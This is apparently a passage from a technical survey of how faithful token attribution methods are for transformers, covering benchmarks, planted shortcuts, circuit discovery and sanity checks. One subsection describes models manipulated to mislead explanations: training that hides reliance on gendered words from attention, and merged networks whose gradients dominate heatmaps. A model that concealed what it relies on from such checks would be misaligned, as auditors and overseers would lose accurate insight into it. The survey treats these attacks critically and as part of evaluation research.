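| Attention, mean | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

LTP's lead is small on SQuAD, where a few words of the passage contain the answer, and large on IMDb, where sentiment is spread over the whole review. On disruption alone, attention narrowly beat LTP on the first two datasets. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* attributes the lead on IMDb to following both the content that attention moves and the matches that direct it. That explanation is plausible but untested, because the comparison omits AttnLRP, the most similar method, which splits products in the same way and uses the same approximation of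 the softmax. The table may therefore show that this family of rules beats gradients and attention, rather than that LTP improves on AttnLRP.

The paper acknowledges that zeroed embeddings may be out-of-distribution. As a check, it compares LTP with activation patching, which overwrites one internal component and reruns the model. The two methods' scores correlated at 0.80 across 1,024 attention heads. This supports LTP's scores for heads, but the check doesn't cover token scores, where the out-of-distribution problem arises.

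In both this comparison and Grad-ELLM's, raw attention did better than plain gradients at choosing which tokens to remove from a film review. Separate teams ran the two comparisons, and neither was promoting raw attention, so this is probably their most trustworthy shared result.

### Training a model to meet the test

Training on masked texts meets only one of the two conditions for faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, validity. The other, agreement, concerns the size of each effect. If $\Delta$ is the change in the target's logit when someone masks a token and $\hat\Delta$ is the change that the scores imply, then

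$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

for a stated tolerance $\xi$. Suppose "superb" has a score of 1.9 and masking it lowers the logit by 2.2. The score agrees at a tolerance of 0.5 but not at 0.1. Comprehensiveness can't detect this error, because "superb" comes first in the ranking either way.

To ensure validity, Guide Labs, the company behind the work, trained an eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, by masked diffusion. Training divides each text into blocks and draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 for each block. Each token in the block is masked with that probability, and the model learns to restore the missing tokens. Because all rates are equally likely, every number of masks, from none to the whole block, is equally likely too. A text with one masked word is therefore as typical of the training data as a text with half its words masked. Madsen and colleagues had used similar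 masking in fine-tuning, and Steerling-8B extends it to pre-training, on 1.2 trillion tokens.

A model trained with masks may still fill a masked position with a guess from context, as BERT may. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* nonetheless describes its mask as a learned sign of "no information at this position". The paper also computes its token scores with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the reference. It claims that the model was trained on every state along the path from mask to word, but training included only the two ends of the path, not the embeddings between them.

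The approach also requires using a different model. After instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six standard benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for Llama 3 8B, which was trained with far more compute. The lower score may be acceptable in applications where explanations matter most, but the approach doesn't help anyone who has to explain Llama.

Even when masking is valid, its effects may not match the token scores. The four interpretability metrics for Steerling-8B measure the human-readable concepts inside the model, not how well its token scores predict the effect of masking.

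## Experiments with a known answer

If removing the top-scored word doesn't change a prediction, the heatmap may be wrong, or other words may carry the same evidence. These cases are hard to distinguish with a deletion test, because nobody knows in advance what the model relied on. Some experimenters therefore set up cases where they do know. Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks on artificial languages. Others plant a cue in ordinary text, choose a task where grammar determines the answer, or train a model to follow a circuit they designed. They then check whether attribution methods identify what the model relied on.

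### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but fails on slightly different data. For example, BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews learn to ignore most of a review that contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts of their own to test whether attribution methods expose such rules.

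They used single sentences from film reviews (SST2), full IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of real texts, into which they inserted special tokens that fixed the label:

- Single token: #0 anywhere in the text means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- Token in context: #0 or #1 fixes the label only if another special token is also present.
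- Ordered pair: both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

For the two-token rules, they also inserted one of the tokens into part of the original data without changing the labels, so that neither token alone indicated the label.

They then verified that the models had learned the rules. BERT and an LSTM both got at least 99.7% right on test sets where every text contained a shortcut. The same architectures trained on the original data got 50% on these test sets, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Accuracy on the unmodified test sets fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the models still performed the original task almost as well.

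The main measure is precision. If the shortcut has one token, precision is the share of texts in which that token gets the highest score. If it has two, precision is the average share of the two top-scored tokens that belong to the shortcut, so a method that always ranks only one of them in the top two gets 0.50. "Gradient length" in the table is the length of the gradient vector at each token. Integrated Gradients uses the mask token as its reference for BERT and zero vectors for the LSTM.

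| Model and method | SST2: single | SST2: context | SST2: ordered | IMDB: single | IMDB: context | IMDB: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
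| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

No method is best in every case. Gradient length is nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it usually finds only one token of a two-token shortcut. Gradient times input does much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Success on the easiest shortcut is also a poor guide to success on harder ones. On the LSTM with IMDB reviews, gradient times input always finds the shortcut when it is a single token, but its precision is only 0.35 when the token works only together with another.

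Small choices within a method matter as much as the choice of method. Averaging the coordinates of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowers precision on single tokens from 0.99 to 0.41 on all three datasets, presumably because positive and negative coordinates cancel. For Integrated Gradients on BERT, a padding token was a slightly better reference than the mask token on SST2 (0.79 against 0.71 for single tokens) but far worse on IMDB (0.28 against 0.99). Raising the number of points on the path from 100 to 1,000 hardly helped.

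Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero vectors had exactly the same precision on BERT as gradient times input for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. This is probably because the output of layer normalization doesn't depend on the scale of an embedding. If the attribution covers the whole embedding, the gradients along the path differ only in size, so averaging them can't change the ranking. The scores also nearly cancel, so the ranking means little for either method.

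### Strong cues and ordinary text

Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length to anyone who suspects that a simple combination of tokens decides BERT's label. That advice fits their evidence, which comes from only one training run per model, but it doesn't extend to every use of a heatmap.

A planted token decides the label alone or with one partner, whereas the evidence in an ordinary review is spread over many words. Precision covers only the top one or two tokens, so a method can score 1.00 even if it ranks the rest at random. The test also doesn't penalize gradient length for having no sign, because the planted tokens always support the prediction.

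The two-token shortcuts also do not test whether a method measures interactions. A method passes if it gives both tokens high scores, even if nothing in its output shows that the tokens work only together.

In Huang and Chan's deletion test on ordinary SST2 sentences, plain gradients did slightly worse than random scores on Llama. Bastings and colleagues used a different model and test, so the results don't contradict each other. But near-perfect precision on planted tokens doesn't guarantee a useful ranking elsewhere. The protocol seems most useful for a developer who suspects a particular shortcut and can plant a similar one in their own data to see which method finds it.

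### Agreement between subject and verb

Grammar can supply an answer without changing the text or the model. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues applied this rule to about 29,000 real sentences. The target is the logit of the verb form the model prefers minus the logit of the form with the opposite number, such as "are" minus "is". A good heatmap should highlight the subject, which they located with an automatic parser. They scored only sentences where the model preferred the correct form.

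The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. ALTI-Logit extends ALTI to a single target. It splits the logit among the model's blocks and traces the attention blocks' part back to the tokens, but does not trace the feed-forward blocks' part.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
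| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| CP-LRP | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Gradient | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

AttnLRP, which passes relevance through the softmax, does best on Llama and at least as well as any other method on BERT. ALTI-Logit does best on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking of methods changes between such similar architectures. On Llama, ALTI-Logit also gives a large score to the special token that opens every text. It multiplies scores across layers, as rollout does, so scores may build up on that first token and partly explain why it does worse on Llama.

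As in the shortcut experiment, the size of the gradient is a good guide on BERT-base. On Llama it is barely better than random. Bastings and colleagues suggested that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy than an LSTM's. But GPT-2 and Llama have residual connections too, so those connections can't be the whole explanation.

The grammar test's answer key may be wrong, because grammar determines which verb form is correct but not how a model arrives at it. In "Both keys to the cabinet are on the table", the word "both" already shows that the subject is plural. In "The keys that were missing are on the table", "were" does too. BERT may also use words after the verb, such as "themselves". A model that used these cues would get the verb right, but a faithful heatmap would score lower for showing them.

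The benchmark has no check like the one Bastings and colleagues made with their two sets of models. One could add one by changing only "keys" to "key" in each sentence and keeping the sentences where the model's preference flips.

A high score is still informative. None of the methods uses grammatical information, so if AttnLRP finds the subject in 88% of sentences and random scores find it in 24%, Llama's computation must give the subject some special role. A method that favoured nouns would also beat random scores, though probably by less. Low scores are harder to interpret. No method placed more than 41% of its positive credit on the subject, and the rest could be error or credit correctly given to other cues.

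Another of the four measures required a positive score for every token of the subject and a zero or negative score for every other token. Most methods did worse on it than random scores did. Arras and colleagues sensibly concluded that the measure was at fault.

The answer key can also contain mistakes. An earlier version of this test, which Ferrando and others used in 2023, marked the first subject in the sentence as the answer even when the verb belonged to a different subject. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when a subject token always ranks first, was about 0.60 with the faulty key and 0.81 with the corrected one. This difference is larger than the one between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP.

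### Components of a circuit

Attribution methods can also score a model's internal components, such as attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the connections (edges) between them. The aim is usually to find a circuit, a small set of components that performs a given task. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on four tasks and four open models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B.

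In one task the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Each input has a counterfactual partner, for instance a version where the correct answer is "John". To test a circuit, the benchmark replaces the activations of everything outside it with the activations from the partner. If $m$ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the partner's answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

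$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component replaced. Suppose $m$ is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit. Then $f$ is 6/8, or 0.75.

An attribution method ranks the components, and keeping the top share $k$ gives a circuit $C_k$ of any size. Two metrics summarize the resulting curve:

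$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that favour the original answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero when circuits of every size behave like the full model.

Nobody knows the true circuits of GPT-2 or Llama, so these metrics are perturbation tests on components. Mueller and colleagues know the true circuit of only one model, which they trained to complete the "Mary and John" sentences through a circuit they had specified. For that model they report the AUROC, the probability that a random edge in the circuit ranks above a random edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

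| Method | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, Integrated Gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same, Integrated Gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
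| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Edge activation patching replaces one edge at a time and measures the effect, like leave-one-out for components. Edge attribution patching approximates that effect with a gradient, like gradient times input with the counterfactual as the reference. The information flow routes method identifies components whose output resembles the next component's input. Uniform gradient sampling learns which edges to keep.

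The direct measurement had the best CMD on GPT-2, but on the known circuit it did worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues note that it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Information flow routes found the known circuit as well as one of the Integrated Gradients variants did, yet on Qwen they had almost the same CMD as random circuits. The columns come from different models, so the comparison isn't strict, but it gives little reason to assume that the method with the best faithfulness curve has found the right components.

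Later methods improved the curves. GIM, which softens the softmax on the backward pass, had an average CPR of 2.13 on the benchmark's public test set, compared with 1.56 for edge attribution patching with Integrated Gradients over inputs and 0.27 for random scores. On CMD it scored about the same as the Integrated Gradients variants, and Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage is in distinguishing positive from negative contributions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition using the same benchmark, found that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

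### Nested masks

The largest CPR so far comes from a method that learns the ranking. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give each component $H$ a score $s_H$, which starts at zero. Each training step draws a budget $k$ at random and turns the scores into soft masks between 0 and 1 that sum to $k$:

$$\alpha_H = \sigma(s_H + c_k), \qquad \sum_H \alpha_H = k$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $c_k$ is the constant for which the sum has the required value. A component with mask $\alpha_H$ outputs $\alpha_H$ times its normal activation plus $1 - \alpha_H$ times its activation on the counterfactual. The method then measures how well the model keeps its original answer and adjusts the scores by gradient descent.

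With three components scored 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask grows with the budget and their order never changes, so each circuit is contained in the next larger one. Earlier mask-learning methods needed a separate training run for each circuit size, which takes about 50 times as much compute, according to Arora and colleagues.

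The method is closely related to gradient attribution. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores equal a version of Integrated Gradients, shifted by a constant, and further training moves them away from it. Arora and colleagues argue that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, because an ordering doesn't have to satisfy completeness and because the user chooses the loss that the method optimizes. They are right that the theorem doesn't prove that the method fails, but whether the ordering answers a user's question still depends on the loss.

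Edge-level Matryoshka Attribution has an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, and the runner-up has 1.95. Arora and colleagues themselves identify two flaws in CPR.

The logit difference has no upper limit, so faithfulness far above 1 at some circuit sizes can hide poor results at others. Suppose one component adds 6 to the logit difference, another subtracts 5, and the empty circuit's difference is zero. The full model's difference is then 1, and a circuit that leaves out the second component has a faithfulness of 6. The circuit gets a high CPR even though its logit difference is six times the full model's.

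The metric also gives too much weight to large circuits. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the components, but it computes the area under the curve on a linear scale, so the interval from 50% to 100% gets half the weight. A random ordering has a faithfulness near 0 at 50% and 1 at 100%, where the circuit contains every component. That interval therefore contributes about 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25, nearly all of the 0.27 that a random ordering scores. The range up to 1% of the components, which covers the circuits small enough for a person to study, gets less than 1% of the weight.

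Because the logit difference is unlimited, CPR can exceed 1, the score of a method whose circuits match the model at every size. By the definitions above, CMD is at least the distance between CPR and 1, so Matryoshka Attribution's average CPR of 5.6 implies an average CMD of at least 4.6, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. The method was trained here to maximize the logit difference, which CPR also measures, and it might do well on CMD with a different loss. Its lead on CPR shows that it is good at finding components that push towards the answer, but not that its circuits behave like the model.

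Arora and colleagues propose a better metric, compactness. It counts how often the circuit still prefers the original answer, so exaggerating that preference doesn't raise the score. It also averages over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight. On this metric, Matryoshka Attribution beats Integrated Gradients for some types of component but only comes close for others. Drawing small budgets more often in training puts it ahead but lowers its CPR somewhat. The method also learns one ranking per dataset, so it can't yet produce a heatmap for a single text.

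### Methods that agree with one another

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether a result can be trusted because several methods share it when the correct answer is unknown. They used the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their autoencoder has 32,768 features for layer 7 of GPT-2 Small.

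They trained a small classifier to predict the sentiment of SST2 sentences from 116 of the features, and scored each feature's contribution with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. They then increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" changed.

The three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The signs of the methods' scores did not predict the direction of the effects. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the experiment with ten random draws of 20 features each, no correlation remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

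The scores explain the classifier, but the effects come from GPT-2, so these figures don't show that the methods are unfaithful. Even a perfect explanation of the classifier would fail this test if GPT-2 used the features differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this set-up deliberately, to test whether the scores are informative about the language model. The result does undermine the use of agreement between the methods as evidence about GPT-2. All three methods explained the same classifier from similar reference points, which is enough to make them agree whether or not their scores describe GPT-2.

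They also built 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference, either by appending a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or by deleting a sentence's only sentiment word. They then checked whether the scores on the edited sentence picked out the features whose activation had changed. SHAP had an AUROC of 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52, close to chance, for deletions, even though GPT-2's logits moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs.

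Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A simpler explanation is that the scores describe the edited sentence, where the deleted word's features are mostly inactive and so contribute little. Token heatmaps have the same limitation. If a model classifies a review as positive because the review contains no complaint, there is no token to highlight.

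## Stress tests: randomized weights, manipulation and disagreement

Planted tokens and grammar provide a known correct attribution only in special cases. Nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary film review, but tests can still detect some faults in an attribution method. If a heatmap stays the same after someone replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, a developer can't use it to find out what the model learned.

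### Random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built a test on this idea for image classifiers. They had noticed that some published heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any model.

The test starts with a trained network and its heatmap for a picture. The experimenter gives the output layer random weights, computes the heatmap again, and repeats this layer by layer towards the input until no learned weights remain. In a second test, the experimenter trains another network on shuffled labels until it gets more than 95% of the training examples right. That network has memorized its examples and does no better than chance on new ones, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

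Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed even when every weight was random. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had lost their learned weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

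The outline remains because both methods multiply a gradient by the input, or by the input minus the reference, and this multiplier doesn't depend on the model. If the reference is black, a black pixel gets a score of zero for any network.

### The test on BERT

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test on a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2, using Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplier. On images, only the version without the multiplier changed much. On text, both versions changed, and the median cosine similarity to the original scores (1 for the same pattern, 0 for unrelated ones) was close to zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute this to the way a token's score is summed over the coordinates of its embedding, where positive and negative terms cancel and leave little of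 the multiplier's pattern.

They conclude that heatmaps are more sensitive to random weights on text than on images. The evidence is thin. They made ten random draws per layer, checked the results on ten inputs, and used different similarity measures for images and text. When they used rank correlation for both, the median correlation was near zero for text, and the correlation for images also dropped to about zero after the first randomization, with or without the multiplier.

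The median similarity can also be near zero when the sizes of the scores have barely changed. Suppose the target stays the same logit, and the random weights of the output layer are as likely to be positive as negative. Ignoring constant terms, every draw then has an equally likely counterpart that reverses the sign of the target, and with it the sign of every Integrated Gradients score. The similarities to the original heatmap are therefore symmetric around zero.

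A useless method can pass the randomization test for the same reason. For example, a method could score each word by multiplying its number of letters by the target's value. Randomizing the output weights would keep the signs of all the scores half the time and reverse them the other half, so the average similarity between the original and randomized scores would be zero.

The letter counter's average *absolute* correlation would be 1, which would expose it. This average must be compared with what chance would produce, though, since short texts produce large correlations by accident. For "it is such a fantastic movie", one of Kokhlikyan and colleagues' examples, rank correlations between unrelated scores have a standard deviation of about 0.41 with [CLS] added in front.

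### When a heatmap ought to stay the same

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the randomization test ranked methods in nearly the reverse order of a deletion test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on the randomization test but clearly beat the gradient methods at predicting the effect of covering parts of an image with blurred patches. Several of Binder's team had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their two objections can be checked independently.

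One objection concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure for comparing heatmaps of images. It contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01, two maps with a covariance of 0.5 get 0.50, and two maps of pure noise get 0.005. Low similarity counts as success, so noise passes the test almost perfectly. Plain gradients of ReLU networks are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

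The other objection is that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomized. The model is $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers, which keep their learned weights, and $g$ is the upper layers, which get random ones. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a feature, $f$ can't respond to it either, whatever $g$ is. For example, if the lower half of a text classifier discards commas, a faithful method gives commas a score near zero before and after randomization.

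Residual connections have a similar effect, because they carry information past the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, an image classifier with such connections, the new logits still correlated significantly with the old ones. BERT and Llama have residual connections too, so similar heatmaps after partial randomization may be correct for these models.

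The results of a weight-randomization test also depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, in which case similar heatmaps are not evidence against the method. They made composite images, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determines the label. The heatmaps of a trained network covered only the espresso, while those of a random network covered both objects. This was true for plain gradients and for guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test.

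*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two repairs to the test. One uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. The other replaces the comparison between two heatmaps with a check on whether the heatmap becomes more complex once all the weights are random. These changes may make the test more reliable, and a method that ignores the learned weights on every task deserves rejection. But passing is still a low bar, because a method could respond to the weights in the wrong way.

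### Attention and gradients made to mislead

Jain and Wallace altered attention weights after training. In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues instead added a penalty during training for paying attention to words that a model should not use, such as gendered words. The trained models put very little attention on those words and lost little accuracy, although they still relied on the words.

A transformer has several ways to use a word while giving it little attention. A head can give "she" a weight of 0.01 and a value vector of length 50, which contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 and a vector of length 1. An earlier layer can also copy the information to the position of a harmless word, where later heads can collect it. Checking vector lengths would reveal the first method but not the second.

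In the same year, Wang and colleagues similarly manipulated gradients by merging a trained model with a second network that hardly affects the predictions but has very large gradients, which then dominate the heatmap. This is possible because a small change in a model's output can come with a large change in its slope. For example, adding $0.01 \sin(1000x)$ to a model changes its output by at most 0.01 but its slope by as much as 10.

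Completeness doesn't prevent this. Take two features, the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), and add

$$h(x_1, x_2) = 0.01 \sin\big(500\,(x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

to the target. The output again changes by at most 0.01. Along the straight path, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, so the derivative of $h$ is +5 for $x_1$ and −5 for $x_2$ all the way. Integrated Gradients therefore raises one score by 5 and lowers the other by 5, and the total is still correct. With the same reference, no Shapley value changes by more than 0.02, because it depends only on outputs with each feature fully present or absent. Perturbation methods have their own weakness, since a model can detect texts with missing words and respond to them differently.

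These constructions prove that a model can rely on a word even when the word's attention weight or gradient is small. But the models were built to mislead, and ordinary training doesn't reward a model for hiding what it relies on, so the results can't show how often attention or gradients are wrong about models that nobody has tampered with. Some of the ingredients do occur naturally, such as BERT's large attention weights on short value vectors, but experiments on untampered models are needed to measure how much they distort a typical heatmap.

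The distinction matters most to an auditor who receives a model from a company with something to hide. The auditor can swap "he" and "she" in job applications and count how many decisions change. This test is much harder to evade than a heatmap because both versions are ordinary applications, with no missing words that the model could use to detect the test.

### Another seed, another heatmap

Fine-tuning involves chance even when nobody interferes. A number called the seed determines the initial weights of the new output layers, the order of the training texts and the units that training temporarily switches off. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, with 200 different seeds. The task was to tell news from opinion in Belgian press articles. They then used Chefer,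 Gur and Wolf's version of LRP to score the tokens of two short news texts and correlated the scores across models:

| Models compared | Test accuracy | Correlation, text 1 | Correlation, text 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 93.1–96.6% | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 100 with the closest accuracies | 95.0–95.7% | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 50 most accurate | 95.7–96.6% | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Restricting the comparison to models of nearly equal accuracy hardly helped. For one news text that all the models classified correctly, the heatmaps from two seeds emphasized punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the heatmap from a third emphasized nouns such as "government" and "European Union".

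Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, found much more stability. They trained BERT twice on each of four sentiment datasets, with different initializations, and correlated the two models' attribution scores. The correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 across four attribution methods. Their study covers more texts and methods but compares only two initializations per dataset. They also used the scores' absolute values. Sentiment may be an easier case because a few strong words often decide the label, while many different cues separate news from opinion. Together, the two studies suggest that stability depends heavily on the task, but neither isolates the cause.

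Wu and Ong's results also show that a stable method can still perform poorly. One of their four methods traces relevance back through the attention weights alone. Its scores correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 between the two models, but deleting its top-ranked words reduced accuracy only slightly faster than deleting random words.

Heatmaps that differ between equally accurate models may still be correct, because the models can rely on different words. Caraker and colleagues' theorem about correlated features starts from the same possibility. One could check whether the heatmaps are correct by deleting words. If one model's heatmap emphasizes quotation marks and another's emphasizes political actors, removing the quotation marks should affect the first model more. Bogaert and colleagues did not run such a test, and they leave open whether unfaithful scores cause part of the variation.

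They argue that explaining a single model may be arbitrary, and give the example of an automated legal judgment for which the explanations differ between equally good models. But if one model made the decision, a faithful explanation of that model is not arbitrary, even if the choice of model was. Variation across seeds matters more for general claims, such as that quotation marks are a sign of news. A researcher making such a claim needs heatmaps from several training runs.

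### Predictions that survive on a few words

In 2018, Feng and colleagues reported a different problem, which they found using a procedure called input reduction. It removes the word with the lowest importance score, recomputes the scores, and repeats this while the prediction stays the same. Often only one or two words remained, and they made no sense to people as a reason for the prediction, yet the models were still confident. The models were not transformers.

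A classifier has to assign some label even to an empty text. If that label is "positive", the prediction for "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" can survive the removal of every word, although "superb" may have been decisive in the full sentence, where it had to outweigh "thin". So if the sentence shrinks to "the" and the label is still "positive", that doesn't show that the heatmap was wrong to discard "superb".

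Input reduction therefore mainly shows how a model behaves on fragments unlike its training data. When Feng and colleagues trained models to be less certain about reduced inputs, the remaining words looked more sensible and accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall. Low sufficiency scores are also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a few words can preserve a confident prediction without being the reason for it.

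### How much the methods disagree

Different attribution methods usually produce different heatmaps for the same text. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) measured these differences for DistilBERT and for a BiLSTM with one attention layer. They trained each model with three seeds on five datasets and scored 500 test texts per run. Each cell in the table is a mean Kendall's τ between two methods' rankings of the tokens. "Attention" means attention rollout for DistilBERT and raw weights for the BiLSTM. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate SHAP based on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, respectively. MNLI, unlike SST-2, contains pairs of sentences.

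| Methods compared | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, MNLI | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
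| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.40 |

Attention agrees poorly with every other method on both models. The other methods agree fairly well with each other on the BiLSTM, especially for single sentences, but not on DistilBERT, where even the two approximations of SHAP are almost unrelated on SST-2.

Jain and Wallace treated attention's weak correlation with gradients and leave-one-out as evidence against it. Neely and colleagues reply that correlation with other methods can't measure validity. If the established methods don't agree with one another on a transformer, they can't serve as a standard for attention. Several rankings may also be reasonable for the same prediction, because each captures only part of the model's behaviour.

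This argument is persuasive, and it also applies to high agreement. On a linear model with a common reference, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value all give the same scores. The higher correlations on the BiLSTM may therefore mean only that it behaves more like a linear model than DistilBERT does. The same caution applies to Xie and Al-Moubayed's results for GPT-2.

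Kendall's τ also exaggerates disagreement for anyone who looks only at a heatmap's brightest words. Suppose two heatmaps of a 20-word text agree on the top two words, in order, and rank the other 18 at random. Of the 190 pairs of words, 37 include a top word, and the heatmaps order all of these the same way. They agree on half of the other 153 on average, so the expected τ is 37/190, or 0.19, which is typical of the DistilBERT columns. In one of Neely and colleagues' examples, almost every method highlighted "technically", but the average τ was 0.01.

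### Errors and different questions

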